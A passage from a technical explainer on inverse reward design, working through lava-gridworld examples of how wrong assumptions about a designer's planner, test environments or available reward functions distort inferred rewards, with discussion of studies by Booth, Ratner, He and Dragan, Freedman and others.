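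The error shows up when a better planner uses the inferred reward. At β = 10 the average beacon weight is 1.99, so a planner that maximises average reward will take up to seven extra steps to touch a beacon. Risk-averse planning helps little, because in about 87% of sets of 20 samples from that posterior, every sample has w = +2. With the slow-learner model and β = 1, the average weight is 0.13, which is less than the penalty for one step, so the planner ignores beacons.

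Some bonuses, such as those used in potential-based shaping, do not cause this problem. The designer gives every position a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential at each step to the agent's reward. Without discounting, these changes add up to the potential at the end of the route minus the potential at the start, so all routes from the same start to the same target receive the same total bonus. A perfect planner therefore behaves as it would without the bonus, and the system draws the same conclusions.

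A designer with a limited agent may have good reason to go beyond such bonuses. Singh and colleagues point out that preserving the optimal behaviour helps little if the agent cannot reach it. Their bird needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, likewise finds that even the best shaping rewards are suboptimal for some agents. His more ordinary example is a bonus for capturing the queen, in a chess program whose designer only wants it to win. Designers in driving research may also have set light collision penalties to help the agent learn, and a system that assumes a perfect planner cannot represent that reason.

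Other rewards change during training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops a method in which a teacher adapts the reward to the learner's current policy. A reward from the middle of this process depends on what the learner could already do, so a system given only that reward would need to know the stage of training to interpret it.

### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

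The study by Booth and colleagues shows how much a reward's effect can depend on the learner. The 30 participants, from four US research universities, were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for the feeding task, and won $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

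Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all (97%) added something to the plain reward for being fed, such as a bonus for quenching thirst, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward. An extra term is therefore weak evidence that the learner needed help, and weak evidence that the designer valued what it rewards.

The researchers retrained agents with three standard algorithms to see whether the rewards worked with more than one: DDQN, which estimates the value of each action, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the agent's policy directly. They counted a participant's submitted reward as overfitted if another reward that participant had tried clearly beat it under at least one of the three. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had submitted an overfitted reward. One participant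 had tried a reward that scored 138,092 steps without hunger over all of training under DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031. The 68% may overstate the problem, since someone who tried four rewards has nine chances to meet the criterion (three other rewards under each of three algorithms). The researchers also didn't use the algorithm settings that participants had chosen for their rewards.

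A separate experiment compared four algorithms (DDQN, A2C, PPO and simple Q-learning) more directly, using 107 rewards that participants had written at some point. All of these rewards made the intended behaviour optimal in easy layouts. With one of them, DDQN scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107. The researchers had selected this reward because the difference was extreme. The gap shrank in 30 more trials but remained large, with 90% intervals of 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. Across all 107 rewards, the performance ranking under one algorithm was at most weakly related to the ranking under another. Rank correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms and 0.25 for PPO and A2C.

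Changing only the discount factor, which controls how much the agent values later rewards, had a similar effect. With Q-learning and 5,196 rewards, the rank correlation between results at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. All these results come from one small task, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

The 107 rewards are a fairly benign case for inverse reward design. In the easy layouts, a perfect planner would do what the designer wanted under any of them, so a system that assumes a perfect planner treats them as interchangeable. It doesn't account for the designer choosing a reward based on how well her learner did, but it also doesn't infer a false preference from that choice.

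The danger comes from rewards whose optimal behaviour is not what the designer wanted. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that quenching thirst mattered more than eating, and that being hungry and thirsty was worst. The resulting reward gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, and its optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. A system that assumes the designer foresaw this policy will infer that she wanted the agent to drink forever.

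She misjudged how the agent would behave because she ranked the states without considering that rewards add up. Of the 30 experts, 83% reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. If the system modelled the agent as behaving the way she expected, it could infer that she wanted the agent fed, even though no real learner behaves that way. But if she tested the agent and kept the reward because she liked what she saw, the observed behaviour is probably better evidence of what she wanted.

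Simulating the real learner for every proxy in Z(w) also takes a lot of computation. A training run in this small grid took 3 to 11 minutes with the three deep-learning algorithms, so a sum over 1,000 proxies, with one run for each, would take 50 to 183 hours. Computing a perfect planner's behavior in a small grid takes much less time, which is a practical reason to assume one but does not make the assumption true.

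### Designers who write to teach

So far, we have assumed that the designer writes whatever reward makes her agent behave well. If she knows that a system will interpret her reward, she may instead write whatever best conveys her intent. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this difference in demonstrations. A literal person does the task well, while a pedagogic person chooses a demonstration that will teach the robot what she wants. If walking on grass is allowed, a literal person may take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

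With written rewards, the two kinds of designer differ most when a term has no effect on behaviour. On the test map without lava, a literal designer has no reason to mention lava, but an instructive designer might add a lava penalty to tell the agent that lava is bad. The standard likelihood does not account for this, so the probability of the true lava weight, −2, stays at its prior value of one third.

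The opposite mistake can do more damage. Suppose the system assumes an instructive designer, who would mention a lava penalty 90% of the time if lava were worth −2 and 10% of the time otherwise. If a literal designer omits lava because her map has none, the system treats the omission as evidence that lava doesn't matter, and the probability of the true weight, −2, falls from 33% to 5%.

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about these mismatches. Let H₀ be the literal person and H₁ the instructive one, and let R₀ and R₁ be the systems that assume each of them. If U is the payoff that person and system share, then

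U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁, by definition, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. Taking an instructive person literally therefore leads to a payoff at least as high as treating a literal person as instructive. The proof doesn't depend on demonstrations, so it also covers written rewards that meet these conditions.

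The ranking guarantees that the worst payoff for R₀ is at least as good as the worst payoff for R₁, which matters most to someone who wants to avoid bad outcomes and doesn't know which kind of person wrote the reward. But reading an instructive person literally can still lose more than the opposite mistake. Suppose the four payoffs, from left to right, are 10, 2, 1 and 0. Reading an instructive person literally then loses 8 compared with reading them correctly, while reading a literal person as instructive loses only 1. If both kinds of people were equally common, R₁ would average 5 and R₀ only 1.5.

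The experimental evidence favours the literal reading more strongly. Milli and Dragan reanalysed demonstrations by 60 people recruited online, who walked through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly, so there were eight possible rewards. Some were paid only for their own walk, while others were told that a learner would watch and that they would also be paid for the learner's score. The system that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal system did with people who were. Even when people were trying to teach, it identified the reward slightly less often than the literal system, though the difference was not significant.

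Part of the reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does so as the instructive model predicts. That model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When the researchers simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the system that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal system's accuracy hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result with real people, so their demonstrations must have differed from the instructive model in other ways too.

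Giving the system a model that mixed literal and instructive behaviour predicted people's actions much better but did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example that has two possible intentions and nine observations. The model that predicts the observations better gives the true intentions a joint probability of 1/8, which is lower than the 4/27 given by the other model. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second figure, but its own tables give 4/27.) A designer model that better predicts which rewards people write may therefore be worse for inferring what they want.

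## Assuming which environments the designer considered

A designer may give lava no weight in her reward because she does not mind it or because she never thought about it. If she had watched her agent cross lava and had minded, she would probably have added a penalty. The missing penalty is therefore evidence that she does not mind lava, but only if she saw lava when designing the reward. Inverse reward design represents this difference through the training environment, which the system must know or guess. A wrong guess can include lava that she never saw or leave out lava that she did see.

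### Lava she never saw

Suppose that the designer dislikes lava (w = −2) and tested on a map that had none. She writes the silent proxy, the one with no lava penalty. On her map it works as well as the penalising proxy, so she has made no mistake. The system, however, believes that she tested on the lava map. With β = 2, it calculates

P(silent | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(w + 0.5)))

which is 0.047 for w = −2, 0.731 for w = 0 and 0.993 for w = +2. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.027, 0.413 and 0.561. The true weight started at 0.333 and has fallen to 0.027.

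The system would reach the same figures for a designer who tested on lava and forgot to penalise it, since it would have the same proxy and assume the same map. A lower β would describe that designer better. For the designer here, who did not test on lava, β = 2 may be exactly right, and lowering it would only discount whatever else she got right. The remedy in her case is to correct the assumed map, which restores the posterior to one third for each weight at any β.

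A risk-averse planner that draws 20 samples from the mistaken posterior misses the true weight 58% of the time. When it does, it takes the direct route and earns −3 instead of the −1.5 it would have earned on the detour. With the correct map, it would miss the true weight in about one of every 3,300 sets of 20 samples.

### Lava the system leaves out

Now suppose the designer did test on the lava map and doesn't mind lava (w = 0). The silent proxy suits her better, so she writes it. The system assumes her map had no lava, so each proxy has likelihood ½ under every weight and the posterior stays at the prior. The cautious planner still allows for w = −2 and takes the detour. The detour earns −1.5, which is 0.5 less than the −1 the direct route would have earned.

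Even with the correct map, the planner would sometimes have taken this detour. The probability of the true weight would have risen only to 0.41, and there would still have been a 42% chance that the planner's 20 samples included w = −2. Averaged over the draws, the loss is 0.87 from assuming lava that wasn't there and 0.29 from overlooking lava that was.

The sizes of these losses are specific to the example. Had the designer liked lava (w = +2), the loss from the needless detour would have been 2.5, which is more than the loss from walking through hated lava. The asymmetry in the inference, however, follows from the formula. If the assumed map has no lava, the lava term cancels and the probability of every lava weight stays the same. If the assumed map has lava that the real one lacked, the bound of Ghosal and colleagues applies, and the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β ×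 loss), where the loss is the reward the designer would have lost by using the proxy on the assumed map, which she never saw. With three imagined lava cells on the direct route instead of one, the loss is 5.5, and at β = 2 the likelihood is below 0.00002. A system that wrongly assumes lava can therefore become almost certain of a false conclusion about the designer's reward.

Wrongly assuming that the designer's test map had no lava does little harm only if the planner is cautious. Suppose the designer tested on lava, wanted to avoid it and wrote the proxy that penalises it. A system that assumes her map had no lava treats the penalty as arbitrary, so its average lava weight stays at zero. If it plans using that average, it walks into the lava and loses 1.5. With the right map, the average weight would have been −1.54 and the system would have taken the detour. In the earlier example, the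 same planner loses nothing extra by wrongly assuming the map had lava, because it takes the direct route either way.

Leaving out an environment can also distort the posterior if the designer had to compromise between maps. Suppose her true lava weight is −0.3 and she writes one proxy for two maps, one with a single lava cell on the direct route and the other with four. The penalising proxy lowers her true reward by 0.2 on the one-cell map but raises it by 0.7 on the other, so it is the better choice overall. A system with a record of only the one-cell map infers a stronger dislike of lava from her choice. At β = 2, it multiplies the odds of −2 against −0.3 by 2.4, when the correct factor is 1.4.

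### What "considered" means

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues variously describe the training environment as scenarios the designer thinks of, situations in which she tested the robot, and terrain she expects it to meet. In their formal definition, it is where she believes the agent will be deployed. Their formula represents all of these as one object, but in practice they can be different sets of environments.

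The environments that the designer ran in testing are the easiest to record. Booth and colleagues found that experts mostly arrive at rewards by trial and error, so there will usually be test runs to log. A log of the runs she watched misses whatever she only imagined, so its errors are mostly omissions, which are the safer kind for a cautious planner. A log of everything the software ran is more dangerous because it can include environments she never considered. No designer could exhaustively test a driving dataset covering several million miles, to use He and Dragan's example. If the system assumes that she considered all of it, it will treat every hazard in the data that she left out of her reward as one she accepted.

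A designer may watch a test that involves a feature without having to consider that feature. In the flight-shopping example of Mindermann and colleagues, the $6 flight in Alice's test was overnight and had a stop. Once she penalised stops, the assistant no longer chose it. Her final reward shows that the $7 nonstop flight was the best on her list, but not how much she would pay to avoid flying at night, because she never had to decide that.

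Environments that a designer only imagined leave no record. She may have pictured lava, decided that she didn't care about it, and never built a map to check. The best a system can do is assign a probability q that she considered lava and average the two likelihoods, q × P(silent | w) + (1 − q) × ½. The table shows the result for a designer who dislikes lava but never considered it, again with β = 2.

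| Assumed probability q that she faced lava | Posterior of w = −2 (true) | Truth among 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 5.3% | 66% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 42% |

Allowing for a small doubt about which map the designer considered therefore helps a good deal. It also keeps the likelihood of the true reward from falling below (1 − q)/2, however large β is.

A designer may also use a few typical cases to represent a whole range. Ratner and colleagues mention a self-driving car whose designer worked in clear weather and failed to specify that it should slow down on wet roads. If she meant her reward for all roads, the training environment is arguably the whole range, and the system should average the behaviour φ(w̃) over it. Rare hazards then have little effect on the average. If one map in a hundred is the lava map and the rest have no lava, a designer with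 w = −2 loses only 0.015 on average from the silent proxy, and the posterior probability of her true weight is 32.7%. Changing only the weight given to the lava map, by treating it as a map she tested, lowers that probability to 2.7%.

### A separate reward for each named map

Much of this guesswork disappears if the system chooses the maps and the designer writes a reward for each. Ratner and colleagues do this. They present training environments M₁ to M_N one at a time, collect a proxy w̃ᵢ for each, and combine them:

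P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M_N).

Each proxy has to work only on its own map, and the system knows which map that was.

In the grid study, no map contained every type of terrain, to imitate real tasks. Designing a separate reward for each of the five maps took less time than writing one reward for all five, and led to less regret on 100 new random maps. Participants also found separate design easier, rating it 5.49 on average against 2.35 for the single reward. In the robot arm study, 60 participants weighed the distance of the arm's hand from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Separate design still led to less regret when the researchers treated the single reward as evidence too and ran it through the same inference.

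In follow-up studies with 20 people for each set of maps, separate design beat joint design when maps contained three or four of the five terrains, and did about equally well when they contained two or all five. Ratner and colleagues had predicted this, because with two terrains the trade-off is trivial, and with five the designer has to weigh all of them on every map, as she would in joint design. In the studies that varied the difficulty and number of maps, separate design took 25.7% less time and incurred 43.6% less regret on average, a smaller gain than in the main studies.

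In one of these follow-ups, the researchers counted how many rewards would produce the desired trajectory on each map. When few rewards did, participants took longer, but regret on new maps was lower because a correct answer ruled out more alternatives. At the extreme, on a map without lava, every value of the lava weight produces the same trajectory. Naming such a map correctly tells the system that the designer's reward is uninformative about lava, and the system needs a map where the lava weight affects the trajectory to learn more.

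### One blind spot in several rewards

Ratner and colleagues treat the proxies as independent given the true reward, which they call a reasonable simplifying assumption. The assumption fails if the designer has a blind spot that affects every map.

A designer who dislikes lava writes rewards for three lava maps in a program that draws lava in the same brown as dirt. She never sees the lava, so all three of her proxies omit it. The system has correct information about which maps she used and that they contain lava, and it cubes the likelihood of one omission. This gives 0.00011 for the true weight (w = −2), 0.391 for w = 0 and 0.980 for w = +2, and the posterior probability of the true weight falls to about 0.00008. A cautious planner that draws 20 samples from this posterior would include the true weight about once in 640 tries. The three omissions have one cause, so they should count at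 most once. Counting them once would put the probability of the true weight at 0.027. A system that accounted for the display would not count them at all, and the probability would stay at 0.333.

The user studies could not reveal this kind of failure, because the target path on each map showed participants which terrain mattered. Regret fell, which suggests that participants' tuning errors were independent enough for the multiplication to help, but this is not evidence about anything a designer overlooks in every environment.

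Software engineers have tested a similar assumption. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, the versions run in parallel, and a voter accepts the majority's output. This improves reliability to the extent that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, reports that 27 programmers worked from common requirements and each version went through a million automated tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. According to a lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Probably not*, extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. The experiment tested programs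 rather than rewards, and the researchers limited their conclusion to the one problem they had set. But the programs were written by different people, while successive proxies come from the same designer, usually with the same tools and the same idea of the task, so there is more reason to expect the proxies to share errors.

Allowing for a shared cause changes the inference considerably. Suppose the system assigns a 10% probability to the designer having a blind spot that makes her omit lava on every map, and otherwise assumes her choices are independent. After three proxies that omit lava, the true reward has a probability of 6.5%, about 800 times its probability under full independence. The probability is already down to 7.5% after the first proxy, so the next two have little effect. The 10% is invented for the example, and the real figure would have to be estimated from records of what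 designers miss.

### Proposing maps on which the reward may fail

He and Dragan go further and let the system look for maps that the designer ought to consider. It starts from her current proxy, computes a posterior, and estimates for each candidate environment M how much her next proxy would reduce its uncertainty about the true reward:

gain(M) = H(w) − average of H(w | her proxy for M)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average runs over the proxies she might write. The system proposes the environment with the largest gain. In the lava example with equal priors and β = 2, a map without lava has a gain of zero as far as the lava weight is concerned. The lava map has a gain of 0.59 bits out of the 1.58 that would settle the question, so the system would propose it.

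They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers and six random starting environments, the inferred reward did better than the designer's own latest proxy. It also did better than rewards inferred from environments picked at random or by difficulty, measured as the closeness of other vehicles and obstacles (p < 0.05). Difficulty was a poor guide to which environments would be useful. One of the most useful proposals was a rather empty road with two other cars, on which the current reward led to a crash. In the study with 14 robotics experts, some of the scenes they rated as the worst failures broke none of the seven rules the researchers used to count violations. In several of these scenes, the car narrowly missed another vehicle.

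The procedure makes the system's record of the training environment more accurate. The experts watched the car drive through each proposed scene under their current reward, which gave the system better grounds than a test log would for assuming they had considered that scene. If a designer sees her agent cross lava and doesn't change the reward, that is evidence that she doesn't mind.

He and Dragan's method still has weaknesses. To save computation, they estimate the gain as if the designer would write the true weights next, which overstates what the system will learn where she is likely to make mistakes. They also assume that each new proxy is independent of the earlier ones, although a designer usually revises a reward by editing the old one. In one version of the method, each revision has to work on every environment so far, and the system reapplies the likelihood for the whole set after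 each round, so the first environment counts again in every later round. If the system wrongly believes that the first environment had lava, and the designer's reward leaves lava out for four rounds, the probability of the true weight falls to 0.000004. In the other version, she writes a reward for the new environment alone, so the error counts only once and the probability is 0.027.

The system can also propose only environments in its collection. He and Dragan say that the method works best if the collection covers everything the car will meet after deployment, and that otherwise the robot may fail in unanticipated ways. *Active Inverse Reward Design* has a related limit. Mindermann and colleagues keep one training environment and vary the rewards the designer chooses between. For instance, they have Alice choose between a reward that selects the $6 overnight flight and one that selects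 an $8 daytime flight. That can reveal a preference about something in the environment that never affected her final choice. But if a map has no lava, her choices can't reveal anything about lava, because the lava term cancels whichever rewards she compares.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the idea to demonstrations as well, by choosing the environments in which a person gives them. It compares this with randomly varied environments to separate the benefit of choosing environments well from the benefit of having several.

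### A model without a training environment

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model the designer quite differently. They write r* for the true reward, r̂ for the proxy and ρ* for the environment in which the agent acts, and assume that

r̂ ⊥ ρ* | r*.

Given what the designer wants, in other words, her proxy carries no information about where the agent will be. The agent learns the environment and then maximises the proxy literally. Under further conditions, they prove that performance can stay above a safety threshold only if

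I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p.

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. D measures how far the threshold lies above what an agent would achieve by optimising an unrelated reward. The number p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that 1/p could be in the millions or billions, which would make a safe proxy impossibly long to specify.

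Much of that size comes from the independence assumption. In the simplest case, the outcomes fall into 1/p groups and only one group is attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so her proxy has to identify a safe outcome in every group. If she had tested in the real environment, she could have written a proxy for the attainable group alone.

The model therefore assumes that the designer's test environment carries no information about the one where the agent will later run. But designers usually choose tests because they resemble deployment. Suppose that a designer with w = −2 and β = 2 tests on the same map where the agent will run. She writes the silent proxy with probability 0.5 if that map has no lava and 0.047 if it has lava in the way. Given her true reward, the silent proxy then favors a map without lava by about ten to one, so the independence assumption fails. *RDA* (2026), which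 is about automating reward design, defines the task in a way closer to designers' usual practice, as finding a reward for a given environment and learning algorithm.

The assumption fits better when an agent ends up somewhere its designer could not foresee, which is the case inverse reward design was invented for. Interpreting the proxy does not by itself avoid the theorem's result. Once the system has fixed its posterior, the average reward is a fixed function of what happens, and so is the worst case over a fixed set of samples. An agent that maximises either of them has the same informational problem if the tests were unrelated to the real environment. However, the theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, which does not hold for the lava map. The reward there is a weighted sum of a few features, so learning that one lava cell is bad shows that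 they all are.

Marklund and colleagues say that their theory covers a reward specified once, before the agent learns about its environment, and they expect an agent to do better if it keeps revising the reward. They say, for example, that the designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, or the agent could ask her about outcomes it is unsure of. Both would give her a chance to consider environments she had left out. They also doubt that correcting failures one at a time is enough. A designer can usually patch a failure once someone has found it, but there may be too many possible failures to list in advance.

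## Assuming which reward functions the designer could have written

A designer may dislike seeing her agent cross lava but still leave lava out of the reward because her software has no lava sensor. Even with a perfect record of her test maps, a system would misinterpret that reward unless it also had information about her choice set, the proxies she could have written.

### Alternatives that nobody records

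Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal a person gives a robot as a choice from a set. The choice set C contains the options she had, and a grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour so that a reward r can score it. The probability that she chooses c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. When a person compares two trajectories, C contains those two. When she switches a robot off, C contains "off" and "do nothing", and ψ turns "off" into a trajectory in which the robot stays where it stopped. For written rewards, C contains the proxies she might have chosen, and ψ gives the behaviour that each proxy produces in the training environment. The formula is then the likelihood of inverse reward design.

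Much of what we infer from a signal depends on which other signals the sender could have chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually infer that not all of the apples are red, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. That inference would be wrong about a speaker who hadn't yet learned the word "all".

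Jeon and colleagues warn that relying on a choice set the system doesn't observe is risky. When a person compares two trajectories, the system knows the choice set because it presented both. A reward designer gives the system only her finished function, which doesn't show which alternatives she rejected or which never occurred to her. Her earlier drafts would show what she tried, but not what she dismissed without trying.

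The formal definition of inverse reward design takes the set of proxies as given, and Mindermann and colleagues also assume the system has access to this set. In practice, the programmer has to pick a set. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated Z(w) with a random sample of weights, they found that it helped to include the candidate true weights w in the sum. This assumes that a designer who wanted w could have written w, which is false if she has no sensor for something she cares about.

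### A designer without a lava sensor

Suppose the designer with a lava weight of −2 tests on the lava map, and the system knows which map she uses. Her software counts steps but cannot detect lava, so the agent takes the direct route whatever penalty she sets per step. The silent proxy is effectively her only option. She would write it whether w was −2, 0 or +2, so the correct posterior equals the prior, one third for each weight.

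The system assumes that she could also have written the penalising proxy. At β = 2, the posterior probability of the true weight falls to 0.027. This is the same as for the designer whose lava-free map the system mistook for the lava map, because in both cases the system treats the designer as having turned down a better proxy.

The remedy here, however, is to give the system a list of the sensors she had, or to give her a lava sensor. Correcting the record of her test maps won't help, because it is already correct. Testing on more lava maps makes the inference worse, because for each one she has to write a proxy that leaves out lava. More lava maps also made the inference worse for the designer whose program drew lava as dirt.

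If the system assigns a 10% chance that the designer had no lava sensor, the true weight has a probability of 7.5%. If it instead assigns a 10% chance that her map had no lava, that probability is 5.3%. The first is higher because a designer without the sensor always writes the silent proxy, whereas a designer on a map without lava writes it half the time.

The missing sensor matters here only because her test map contained lava. If the map had no lava, the lava term would cancel no matter which choice set the system assumed.

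A designer who has a lava sensor but never thinks of using it is in a similar position. We could model her as choosing carelessly, with a low β, or as choosing carefully from a smaller set of reward functions. If we use the smaller set, the system can still rely on the choices she did consider, such as her penalty for grass.

### Five kinds of wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied this error systematically. In the paper's opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, fuller pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

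Economists face the same problem in surveys that ask people what they would buy. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* reports that overlooking the real alternatives respondents have in mind can noticeably bias estimates of welfare, meaning how much people benefit from a good.

Freedman and colleagues write C_H for the person's real choice set and C_R for the set the system assumes. They ask how the two sets relate and where the best option under the true reward lies.

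| | Assumed set is smaller (1) | Assumed set is larger (2) | Sets overlap, and each has options the other lacks (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option is in both sets (A) | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Best option is only in the assumed set (B) | cannot occur | B2 | B3 |

B1 cannot occur because a smaller assumed set lies entirely inside the real one, so it can't contain an option that the person lacks.

The classification leaves out cases where the best option is only in the person's real set. A person who chose perfectly would pick that option, and the system would observe a choice it had considered impossible. Freedman and colleagues say the system should then fall back on some safe behaviour. But a person who chooses imperfectly might pick something else and give no such warning. *I Know What You Meant* (2020), which deals with robots that assist people, points out that adding an observed choice to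 the assumed set is trivial. A system that does this automatically will also get no warning, because it will never find a choice impossible.

The class of an error depends on what the designer wants as well as on the two sets. If the designer without a lava sensor dislikes lava, her best option is the penalising proxy, which only the assumed set contains, so the error belongs to B2. If she doesn't mind lava, her best option is the silent proxy, which she can write, so the same error belongs to A2. In that case the error happens to help, because it raises the probability of her true weight, 0, from 0.33 to 0.41. The system can't determine which class applies without the true reward.

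### Tests with simulated demonstrations

Freedman and colleagues tested the five classes with demonstrations rather than written reward functions. Demonstrations have a large choice set and a simple grounding function, ψ, which returns the demonstrated trajectory.

The experiments used four 20-by-20 grids. The robot starts in the upper left corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the lower right. The goal is worth 2, and the system has to infer the weights on lava and on each time step. For each grid, the researchers collected every trajectory that was optimal under at least one candidate reward. They then randomly drew six pairs of real and assumed choice sets per grid for each class, giving 24 cases per class.

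In each case, a simulated person demonstrated the best trajectory in her real set. The system inferred her reward once with the real set and once with the assumed set, and planned with the average reward each time. Regret was the true reward earned after inference with the real set minus the true reward earned after inference with the assumed set. It was negative when the assumed set led to better behaviour.

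This measure can be zero even when the agent does badly. When the lava sensor is missing, a planner that uses the average reward walks into the lava even under the correct posterior, so the wrong choice set causes no regret, although the agent earns 1.5 less reward than it could. A risk-averse planner would almost always take the detour under the correct posterior, so for it the wrong choice set causes an average regret of 0.87, as the wrong map did.

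| Class | Best option | Assumed set | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | in both sets | smaller | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | in both sets | larger | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | in both sets | overlapping | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | only in the assumed set | larger | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | only in the assumed set | overlapping | 2.059 | 6.38 |

Median regret was 0 in every class, which suggests that a wrong choice set often didn't change the robot's behaviour. The high mean for B3 comes from a few large losses. The largest, 24.7, is about 12 times the value of reaching the goal and accounts for half of the mean. The published mean and standard deviation imply at least one other loss above 9. With 24 cases, the standard error for B3 is about 1.3, so the experiment shows that this class can produce large losses but gives only a rough estimate of the average. The B2 mean is also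 less than two standard errors from zero.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly drawn sets don't resemble the way people overlook options, so they built a fifth grid with a more realistic bias. In this grid, the person considers only demonstrations that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end. This rules out a trajectory that avoids the lava, so she demonstrates a long route that touches lava. The system assumes that she considered the lava-free trajectory and rejected it.

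Regret in this case was 0.666, about three times the average for its class, B2. This is only one case, but overlooking a single trajectory was enough to cause the loss. A reward designer could have a similar blind spot if she assumed that every reward needs a large bonus for finishing.

### How a choice can teach the opposite of the truth

The worst inferences in B3 occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. Adding a third route to the lava map shows how this happens. The route takes 5 steps, crosses three lava cells and passes a flag. The designer still has a lava weight of −2 and no lava sensor, but her software can detect the flag. The system correctly assumes that the flag is worth nothing to her.

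A bonus for passing the flag, meant to steer the agent away from the lava, would instead send it across three lava cells, for a true reward of −7.25. The silent proxy sends it along the direct route, for a true reward of −3, so the designer writes that one. A lava penalty would send it on the detour, for a true reward of −1.5, but she cannot write one.

The table shows what the system infers from the silent proxy at β = 2, depending on which reward functions it assumes the designer could have written. The agent then plans with the average reward on the same map.

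| Assumed options | w = −2 (true) | w = 0 | w = +2 | Route taken | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, flag bonus (correct) | 62% | 38% | 0.03% | detour | −1.5 |
| Silent, flag bonus, lava penalty (B2) | 8.6% | 91% | 0.1% | direct, one lava cell | −3 |
| Silent, lava penalty (B3) | 2.7% | 41% | 56% | past the flag, three lava cells | −7.25 |

With the correct set, the designer's rejection of the route with the most lava is strong evidence that she doesn't like lava. The larger set in the middle row keeps that evidence but adds a lava penalty that she seems to have rejected, so the system infers that lava probably doesn't matter. In the last row, the system has no evidence that she turned down the flag bonus. Its only evidence is that she seems to have preferred a route with lava to one without, so it infers that she probably likes lava, and the agent takes an extra step to cross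 more of it.

In general, suppose the assumed set has n options and the person's choice is the worst of them under her true weights w. Every other option scores at least as high, so the likelihood of her choice under w is at most 1/n. Reversing the sign of every weight makes her choice the best option, so its likelihood under −w is at least 1/n. A system that gave w and −w equal prior probability will therefore favour −w, unless all the options tie, and a higher β makes it more confident. On the lava map only the lava weight can change sign, but the effect is similar.

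If the best option is in both sets, a person who chooses perfectly picks it, so her choice can't be the worst. In B2, the assumed set includes every option she passed over. The online explainer *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* gives the example of a person who picks the best of ten options, in which case the assumed set contains at least nine worse ones.

This protection fails if the person had only one option, because then she rejected no alternatives. The designer who could write only the silent proxy is an example of this case, which the explainer dismisses as impractical. Her one option is the worst in the assumed set, and +2 becomes the most probable lava weight, even though the error is in B2.

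Freedman and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a simulated person who must choose between two bad trajectories and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. In the B2 example, the assumed set also contains shorter trajectories with the same amount of lava, so the system correctly infers that lava is bad but wrongly infers that spending time on the grid is good. In the B3 example, the assumed alternatives are shorter and cross less lava, so the system infers that the person wants a long trajectory and as much lava as possible.

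### When opposite errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also prove that a wrong choice set can have an expected regret of zero. Write R(C, c) for the true reward an agent earns if it assumes the choice set C, observes the choice c and acts on what it infers. If the real set is X and the system assumes Y, then

Regret(X, Y) = R(X, c) − R(Y, c).

The theorem has two premises. The person would make the same choice c from either set, and mistaking X for Y is as likely as mistaking Y for X. The first premise means that swapping the sets only changes the sign:

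Regret(Y, X) = R(Y, c) − R(X, c) = −Regret(X, Y).

By the second premise, each error is as likely as its opposite, so they cancel and the expected regret is zero.

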